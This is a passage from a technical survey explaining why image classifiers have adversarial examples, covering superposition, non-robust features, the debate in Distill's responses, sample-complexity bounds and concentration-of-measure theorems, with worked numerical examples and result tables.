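In the networks described so far, there was enough room for a separate unit for every pattern. Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so that some of them must overlap. Here a feature is a pattern that the network detects, such as fur or a wheel, and the layer represents it as a direction $f_i$ in the space of its activity. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$, the layer's activity is the sum of all the $a_i f_i$. The next layer can read off the strength of feature $j$ by taking the inner product with $f_j$, which gives

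$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\, (f_i\cdot f_j).$$

The second term is interference. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions.

Suppose such a layer has to store three features, two of which are 80 degrees apart, at $f_1=(1, 0)$ and $f_2=(0.17, 0.98)$. When only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 0.17 instead of zero. If the features seldom occur together, the network can remove this error with a bias of −0.2, which keeps the ReLU inactive. In a larger layer, however, 100 features might each overlap with the same target feature by 0.17. The linear argument then applies to features instead of pixels, because an attacker who raises each of the 100 by only 0.05 adds about 0.87 to the target's reading, far more than the bias can offset.

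Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea that superposition, the storing of features so that they overlap, can make models vulnerable to adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues had proposed this in 2022. Their toy model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them the model stores in superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models, with each feature present anywhere from always to a tenth of the time, and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the model stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

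They also tested the opposite direction by training models adversarially, which reduced the number of features stored per dimension. The average interference in an ordinary model was about twice that in a robust one. This comparison kept the data the same, which helps address a weakness of the first experiment, where changing how rare the features were also changed the test inputs. However, some robust models were more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the amount of superposition cannot be the only factor. Vulnerability here means a larger reconstruction error, because the toy model does not classify anything.

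The evidence from real networks is less direct. Nobody can list all the features in a trained image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. They compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different adversarial budgets. More robust networks had smaller reconstruction errors for the same number of active features, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. Adversarial training caused this difference, but the error is only a proxy for superposition, because activity that varied in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlapped.

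In the last stage of the network, the same autoencoders had 2.8 times as many active features for PGD examples as for clean images. This increase is expected if interference is the cause, but it is only a correlation, and for one-step attacks the increase was only 2%. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so the claim that it causes vulnerability depends on the toy models.

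Some researchers think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Linear classifiers are a problem for this claim because they also have adversarial examples but have no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

Superposition and feature averaging also predict different effects of adding units to a network. Under superposition, a network is fragile because it has too few units to store its features separately, so adding units should help unless the network uses them to store more features. Under feature averaging, training merges features even when there is room to store them separately, so adding units should make no difference. Vardi and colleagues found that networks with 100 hidden units were about as fragile as networks with 8,000. But their random inputs contained no features to store, so the result does not show which explanation applies to photographs.

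## Data explanations: predictive patterns that people do not use

If thousands of faint patterns predict the label on new images, training for accuracy favors a classifier that responds to them, whatever its loss function or architecture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial dataset on which this happens and every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

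### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Each example has a label $y$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1=\begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

The first number is a reliable feature, which matches the label 95% of the time when $p=0.95$. The others are weak features, drawn independently from a normal distribution whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label.

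Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the mean at $0.03y$. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label for about 99.9% of examples.

An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This changes each feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the average of the weak features gives the right label for only about 0.1% of examples. The shift is hard to notice in a weak feature, which has a standard deviation of 1. It also makes little difference to the reliable feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

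The attack adds up many small changes, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. They took the classifier's weights as given, whereas this example explains why a classifier would use such weights, since every weak feature carries a little information about the label. The example also shows why high dimension matters. The average reaches 99.9% accuracy when $\eta$ is $3/\sqrt d$, so when there are more weak features, each can be weaker and a smaller perturbation can reverse them all.

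### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this data, its robust accuracy against a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$, this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy.

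The factor of 19 comes from two groups of inputs that a classifier cannot tell apart. The attack gives the weak features of a positive example exactly the distribution they have in a negative example. On clean data, inputs that combine $x_1=1$ with weak features from this negative distribution are negative examples with a misleading reliable feature, and they make up 5% of the negative class. Under attack, 95% of the positive class looks like this too. A classifier that labels such inputs "positive" gets the attacked examples right and the clean ones wrong, so each percentage point of clean accuracy it gives up can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

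More training data would not remove the conflict, because the bound applies to every classifier, including the Bayes-optimal one, which has the lowest possible error on the distribution. For slightly stronger weak features, with $\eta$ at least $4/\sqrt d$, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives a linear support vector machine more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training instead makes it use the reliable feature, which gives it a clean and robust accuracy of $p$.

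Linear classifiers for MNIST behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier from ordinary training by keeping only the pixels that correlated well with the label. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. However, weak correlations in a finite training set can be accidental, so some of the weight on weakly correlated pixels may not reflect real patterns.

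With few training images, adversarial training raised networks' clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but with the full training sets it lowered it. This would be expected if ordinary training needs many images to learn the weak features and adversarial training prevents a network from using them.

The theorem depends on $p$ being less than 1. If the reliable feature were perfect, a classifier could use it alone and be both accurate and robust. People recognise most photographs without using imperceptible patterns, which suggests that many images have a nearly perfect reliable feature. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which training with any standard loss produces a fragile classifier, although a perfectly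 accurate and robust one exists. Predictive but fragile patterns can therefore make trained models vulnerable even where accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned the distinction between reliable and weak features into general definitions. A feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if, for some $\rho>0$,

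$$\mathbb E\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho ,$$

which means that it correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some }\gamma>0 .$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the second condition fails even for $\gamma=0$, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. Applied to the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the definitions give these values:

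| Feature | Correlation with the label, clean | Correlation after a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak features, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

On clean data, the average predicts the label better than the reliable feature does, so training only for clean accuracy does not favor the reliable feature.

The definition also covers functions that add a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one, a weakness that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. One example is the score $0.0175\,x_1+x_2$ from the tilted boundary in two dimensions. It predicts the class almost perfectly, but a tiny change to $x_2$ reverses its prediction, so it counts as a non-robust feature even though $x_2$ alone is unrelated to the class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous for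 a similar reason. He argues that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The definition therefore cannot settle whether fragile predictive patterns exist in photographs, so the case for them depends on experiments.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed how fragile features arise when the two classes have normal distributions with the same variances and opposite means, $y\mu$ for label $y = \pm 1$. If the coordinates are independent, the most accurate classifier gives coordinate $i$ a weight of $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance. Suppose the first coordinate has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05. The second predicts the class better, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero and the first's is only one. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and gets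 98.7% of inputs right, but its boundary is only 0.125 from each class mean.

The data make this classifier sensitive to small changes in the second coordinate, while an $L_2$ budget treats a change in either coordinate as equally large. Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability to this mismatch. They show that, for a small budget and a slightly relaxed version of the problem, adversarial training learns the true means but replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with

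$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ tends to grow with the budget. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, the two weights become nearly equal. The distance to the boundary rises from 0.125 to 0.77, and clean accuracy falls to 86%. Tanay and Griffin also described boundaries that lean on low-variance directions, but they attributed the tilt to overfitting. Here the low-variance coordinate helps on new data as well.

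### A training set that gives some robustness

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, a network trained in the ordinary way on images without them should be more robust. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide which features to keep.

They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 against $L_2$ perturbations of length 0.5. For each training image $x$, they then picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to $x$. In symbols, they minimised

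$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

over the new image $x_r$, where $g$ gives the outputs of that layer. The new image received the label of $x$. Patterns that the robust network ignores should come mostly from the random starting image, and those have no connection with the label. Finally, they trained a new network on these images by ordinary methods and tested it on unprocessed test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

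| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control rules out the processing as the source of the robustness, because both sets of images went through the same procedure and only those from the robust network made the new network more robust. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the first, so the images were not simply encoding the first network's weights.

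The new network was still much less robust than the one that produced its training images. Part of the gap comes from the difference between processed and natural images. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 62.49% on processed test images and about 48% on natural ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and tested the result with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 18.93% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, fairly close to the original figure. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, it was 12.37% in one comparison and 3.52% in another. The $L_\infty$ budget is harsher because it allows perturbations with an $L_2$ length of up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image. Li and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability does not come from the data alone.

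The experiment refutes the claim that ordinary training makes networks equally fragile on every dataset. It is weaker evidence that non-robust features explain the whole difference, because adversarial training determined which patterns went into the new images, and the new network recovered only part of the robustness.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The other experiment tests whether the patterns that an attack changes are useful for classifying ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then chose a wrong label for each training image, ran 100 steps of PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 to make the network assign that label, and stored the altered image with the wrong label. For example, a picture of a cat still looks like a cat, but it is labeled "deer" and has a faint perturbation that makes the first network classify it as a deer.

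They trained a new network on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels. In one version, they picked the wrong labels at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so they labelled every cat "deer" and every deer "dog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

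| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version that labels each image as the next class is the stricter test. A network that learned to label cat-like pictures "deer" would fit its training set but get ordinary test images wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy on those test images, the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned must also apply to unperturbed images.

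Ilyas and colleagues checked this by also scoring the network against the shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as correct for a cat. It agreed with the shifted label for 16.2% of the test images. When they made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the pattern reversed, and the new network agreed with the true label for 5.8% of the images and with the shifted label for 65.5%. Perturbations of that size hardly change a robust network's answers, so they gave the new network little to learn from, and it relied on the visible picture instead.

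The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues shows why this can work. If we shift each weak feature of an example with label $y$ by 0.06 against $y$ and replace the label with its opposite, $t=-y$, the mean of the weak features changes from $0.03y$, or $-0.03t$, to $0.03t$. They then relate to the new label exactly as they did to the old one. The reliable feature is unchanged, so it has the opposite sign to the new label 95% of the time. The most accurate classifier for the relabelled data uses both kinds of feature, but the weak ones dominate, and it classifies 99.4% of clean examples correctly.

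Learning from perturbations works in this example once the attack reverses the weak features strongly enough to outweigh the reliable one. A shift of 0.03 would cancel the correlation between the weak features and the new label without reversing it. The new classifier could then learn only from the reliable feature and would get 95% of clean examples wrong. With a shift of 0.04, the weak features have a mean of $0.01t$, and the best classifier on the relabelled data gets about 94% of clean examples right.

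### Robust features in the perturbations

The online machine learning journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper in 2019. One possibility they raised was that the perturbations carried traces of robust features. In the version with random labels, a visible pattern in the original image, such as a cat's outline, is unrelated to the new label. But the attack can strengthen that pattern slightly when the new label is "cat" and weaken it slightly when it is not. A new network could learn this small correlation and then find the same pattern at full strength in ordinary images.

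Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten linear features from a robust linear classifier. He trained a linear model on these features alone and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 23.5% when the training labels were random wrong classes, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but only 6.81% when each label was the next class. Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound on the leakage, because non-linear features might leak more.

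The results from random labels therefore overstate what non-robust features contribute. The 43.7% accuracy from the stricter version is better evidence, because the visible patterns in that version point to the wrong class and a small perturbation cannot reverse them. Goh found no leakage there and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy.

### Information from the first model

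In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) proposed that the labels carry information about the first network, whether or not the images contain adversarial perturbations. Distillation transfers what one model has learned to another, usually by training the new model to copy the first model's answers. Wallace showed that the first model's mistakes alone can be enough for this transfer.

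He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and discarded those it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 unaltered images, with the first network's wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 43.7% in the experiment with perturbations.

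In a more extreme test, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of MNIST test digits, or 94.5% after he adjusted the brightness statistics of the clothing pictures to match those of MNIST. Although the pictures contained no digits, the labels contained information about which shapes the first network associated with each digit.

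Wallace also gave random labels to 32 random points in a plane and trained a small network to fit them. A second network, trained only on relabelled adversarial examples for the first, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, where guessing would get about 16. Random labels contain no real pattern, so the second network must have recovered part of the boundary that the first had memorised. The experiment is very small and tests the second network on the first network's training points instead of new ones, but it shows that relabelled adversarial examples can pass on a decision rule unrelated to any general pattern in the data.

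Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that distillation takes place but say that it supports their account. Their new networks could have different architectures from the first, so its weights could not transfer directly to them. The new networks must have learned the first network's features instead, and a network that learned useless features would do badly on the test images. They suggest the same explanation for Wallace's result. An early network might label a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a new network can learn that association from the mistake.

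This reply answers part of the objection. High accuracy on new images does show that the new network learned something predictive. But Wallace's unaltered images show that a network can learn from wrong labels without using non-robust features, since a green background is a robust feature. The evidence for non-robust features comes from the version in which every label moves to the next class. A network could learn those wrong labels from the visible content alone, yet the new network gave the test images their true labels more than twice as often as the shifted ones.

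That version has another possible explanation. The new network may have ended up with a boundary close to the first network's, as Shamir and colleagues propose in their dimpled manifold model. This could happen even if the attack changed only a coordinate that predicts nothing, such as $x_2$ in the two-dimensional example of the tilted boundary. Ilyas and colleagues expect a new classifier to fail in such a case, because it would connect the informative pattern with the wrong label. A classifier that maximised the margin in that example would fail for this reason, so the outcome depends on which of several possible boundaries training produces.

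### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran asked whether every adversarial example works by adding features of the wrong class. He trained one ResNet18 as the target of the attack and ten more from different random starting weights. He then changed each image to lower

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{wrong}})+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $f$ is the target network and the $f_i$ are the other ten. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct one. A pattern that all the networks associate with the wrong class would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack has to find something specific to $f$.

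He then repeated the relabelling experiment, with the next class as the label. The budgets were 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 2.5 in $L_2$.

| Attack | Target network gives the wrong label | A newly trained network gives it too | New network trained on relabelled images: agreement with true labels | Same network: agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
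| Nakkiran's attack, $L_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned practically nothing about the wrong class. It learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels instead. So perturbations with useful patterns and perturbations without them can both make the same network give the same wrong label.

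There are two reasons for caution. Nakkiran's $L_2$ budget was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the experiment does not establish how common such perturbations are at smaller sizes. The second term of his loss also rewards changes that strengthen the correct class, so the perturbations may contain faint patterns of that class, which would help the new network learn the shifted labels.

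Even so, the experiment is a problem for the broad version of the distillation account. As Engstrom and colleagues point out in their reply to Wallace, the labels match the first network's predictions in both cases, but a new network learns to classify clean images well only from the PGD images. The content of the perturbation therefore matters, not only whether the labels agree with the first network.

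Nakkiran's other example has no fragile patterns in the data. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little random pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer for almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, but became fragile later, when it had to use the pixel noise to fit the wrong labels.

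Engstrom and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can come from overfitting and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that preventing overfitting would not be enough to remove adversarial examples, because networks would still use non-robust features, which predict the label but break easily. They add that the dataset is only part of the cause, since some architectures may be unable to learn those features. These qualifications make the explanation easier to defend but less complete. It no longer predicts how much of a given network's vulnerability comes from non-robust features, and the experiments do not measure that share. The experiments also do not show how the network stores the features, so superposition could make them even more fragile.

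They also say Nakkiran's result supports a link between useful features and transfer, because the perturbations from which a network learned nothing did not fool other networks either.

### Other learning methods

All these experiments test usefulness by training a network on labels, which Li and colleagues argue is too narrow. A meaningless mark stamped on every training picture of one class would predict the label perfectly, yet nobody would call it a real feature of the class. They propose that a real feature should help under several different learning methods.

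They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. For each method, they trained a network on images processed in the same way as the robust training set and its control. They then added a linear classifier that used labels and measured accuracy on the test set. To get the relative usefulness of the features, they divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

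On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features scored 0.433 with contrastive learning. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. There, non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.645 with supervised training, 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

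A simpler explanation is the way the images were made. An image in the non-robust set looks mostly like the random picture the procedure started from, with a faint pattern added to match a different picture. Nothing in learning without labels favours that faint pattern over the visible content, which is unrelated to the label. A method that learns this way could miss the pattern even if the pattern predicted the label perfectly. The low scores therefore show that these features are hard to learn without labels, but the features may still predict the label, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires.

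The comparison still narrows the data explanation, because the features that make supervised networks vulnerable seem to depend on both the images and the task of predicting their labels. If the dataset alone determined which features a network learns, the training objective should matter much less. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same architecture.

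### High-frequency patterns

One candidate for a non-robust feature is high-frequency detail, meaning brightness changes over a few pixels rather than the gradual changes that form large shapes and shading. When researchers removed all but the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, the results looked plain grey to people. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still chose the right label out of 1,000 about half the time. Engstrom and colleagues see this as further evidence that models use predictive patterns that people find meaningless.

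Such faint detail fits the definition of a non-robust feature well, because a perturbation only has to be about as strong as the pattern it reverses. Adversarial training also makes networks less sensitive to changes at middle and high frequencies, but can make them more sensitive to gradual changes across the picture. In one test with artificial fog, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, compared with 55.3% for an adversarially trained one.

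However, the grey pictures show only that high frequencies contain enough information to classify many photographs. They do not show that ordinary networks rely on this information when the whole picture is available, or that attacks work mainly by changing it. Fragile patterns could also exist at lower frequencies. The weak features in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, have no spatial arrangement and are fragile only because each one is faint.

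## Data explanations: too few examples, high dimension and inputs off the data manifold

A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist even when the training set has too few examples for any learner to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this can happen with very simple data, on which a single training example is enough for high accuracy (*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, 2018).

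### Accurate from one example, robust only from many

In their Gaussian model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input of $d$ numbers follows a normal distribution around $y\theta$:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta\|=\sqrt d .$$

The learner does not know $\theta$. It takes one example and uses $w=yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 5. Each learned weight is the right value plus noise about five times as large, and 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. On a new example, the useful parts of the weights add up to a score of about 10,000, while the noise mostly cancels and has a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier gets about 99.99% of new examples right.

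The noise does much more harm under attack. An $L_\infty$ attack lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise cannot cancel in that sum. Here the sum is about 40,700, so an attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$ lowers the score by about 20,300, and the classifier gets nearly every example wrong. With the true weights $\theta$, the same attack would lower the score by only 5,000 and almost never change the predicted label. A robust classifier therefore exists for this data, but training on one example does not find it.

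Averaging $yx$ over more examples reduces the noise:

| Examples averaged | Typical clean score | Score lost to an attack with budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | about 0% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | about 57% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | about 99.6% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | almost 100% |

The noise in a weight shrinks to the size of the true value after about $\sigma^2$ examples, which is 25 here. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy if $\sigma$ is below a constant times $d^{1/4}$. At that limit, $\sigma^2$ grows as $\sqrt d$, so an input with 100 times as many dimensions needs 10 times as many examples for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues proved that about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for budgets up to 1/4. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning method has a robust error of nearly one half, however much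 computing power it uses.

The proof of the lower bound starts from what a learner can know about $\theta$ after $n$ examples. The learner's best estimates of the two class means are $z$ and $-z$. An attacker can subtract $z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given only those $n$ examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker's budget allows this shift if every entry of $z$ is within $\epsilon$ of zero. The estimate stays close to zero when the examples are few and noisy, but more examples move it away from zero until the shift exceeds the budget.

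### Data on which one example is enough

The $\sqrt d$ requirement depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1, much like the black and white pixels of a digit. Each entry matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers still need about $\sqrt d$ examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each entry to 1 or −1 removes every perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to become robust.

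MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the layer made no significant difference. These results fit the theory and may also explain why adversarial training works so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified practically all its training images under PGD attack but only 47% of the test images. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are at present a failure to generalise from limited data.

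Schmidt and colleagues' account disagrees with that of Tsipras and colleagues, in whose dataset every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable and more data cannot help. In the Gaussian model, the best classifier is robust, and a learner with enough data will find it. The CIFAR-10 result is only weak evidence for Schmidt and colleagues' account, because a large network can memorise 50,000 images and the points near them. Robustness on the training set therefore does not prove that an equally robust rule exists for new images. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can lower the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models.

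The extra examples that robust learning requires may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into ordinary mistakes and predictions that change under perturbation. A learner can measure the second part without labels, so they argue that, with enough unlabelled data, learning to be robust can be almost as easy as learning to be accurate.

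### How a rare error comes close to every point

More training examples reduce a classifier's error rate, but in high dimensions even a very low error rate can leave a mistake near almost every input. This happens because of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set that is not tiny. Gilmer and colleagues studied this effect in the task of classifying points by which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, they lie on.

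On the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Suppose a classifier gets 0.1% of this sphere wrong, and its errors form a cap around one pole. A coordinate on the sphere is approximately normally distributed, so the cap begins 3.09 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.14. Most points lie near the equator, so they have to move only about 0.14 to reach an error, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart.

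No other arrangement of the errors would help. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a set of given size grows when one adds everything within a fixed distance of it, shows that a cap is the shape that stays furthest from the other points on average. For any classifier with an error rate of $\mu$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

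$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million increases this distance only from 0.14 to 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million test points. PGD restricted to the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the formula gives a maximum average distance of 0.23. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of various sizes. Wherever they could measure a network's error rate, the average distance was close to the maximum for that rate.

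These distances are less alarming given that the spheres are only 0.3 apart, so even a perfect boundary halfway between them would be just 0.15 from each. But that 0.15 stays the same as the dimension grows, while the distance to a 0.1% error region falls to 0.014 in 50,000 dimensions.

The theorem does not explain why there are errors, since a perfect classifier exists. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with quadratic units, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. It learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data, but when it was trained on a million points, most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length. The resulting errors were too rare to appear in a test of 20 million points. Even when they started the network at a perfect solution, training on cross-entropy introduced errors within 1,000 steps, because the average loss could still fall while the worst-case loss rose. *A Spectral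 View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces an almost perfectly robust classifier on the spheres from a modest amount of data. High dimension puts any errors close to most points, but whether there are errors depends on the loss function, the type of model and the amount of data.

On MNIST, errors could be much farther from the digits than they are in an ordinary trained network. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contains 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to this region is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. So most of the network's vulnerability comes from the location of its errors rather than its error rate.

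### Errors under random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies an inequality of the same kind without assuming anything about how photographs are distributed. It considers noisy copies of an image, which follow a normal distribution because the experimenter adds normal noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the classifier gets a share $p$ of the copies wrong, then at least half of the copies lie within

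$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of an error. The value is exact for a flat boundary, and it is then also the distance from the clean image to the boundary.

If a network gets 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image wrong when $\sigma$ is 0.1, half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, even though the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. A network can therefore be robust around noisy images only if it makes extremely few errors on them. A low error rate under noise permits a large margin but does not guarantee one, which agrees with the finding of Goodfellow and colleagues that training on random noise gave little protection against attacks.

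### Theorems about every classifier

Other theorems extend the argument from spheres to wider families of data. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assume that the inputs follow a concentrated distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube, and that the classifier makes some errors. Under these assumptions, most correctly classified inputs lie close to a misclassified one. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, for some such distributions, an attacker can find these nearby errors in a reasonable time.

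A classifier without errors is exempt from that result but not from the one that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved for images in the cube $[0,1]^n$. They assume that the classifier gives the class in question at most half of the cube, and that the density of the class never exceeds $U$ times the uniform density. For an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, a random image of that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example with probability at least

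$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

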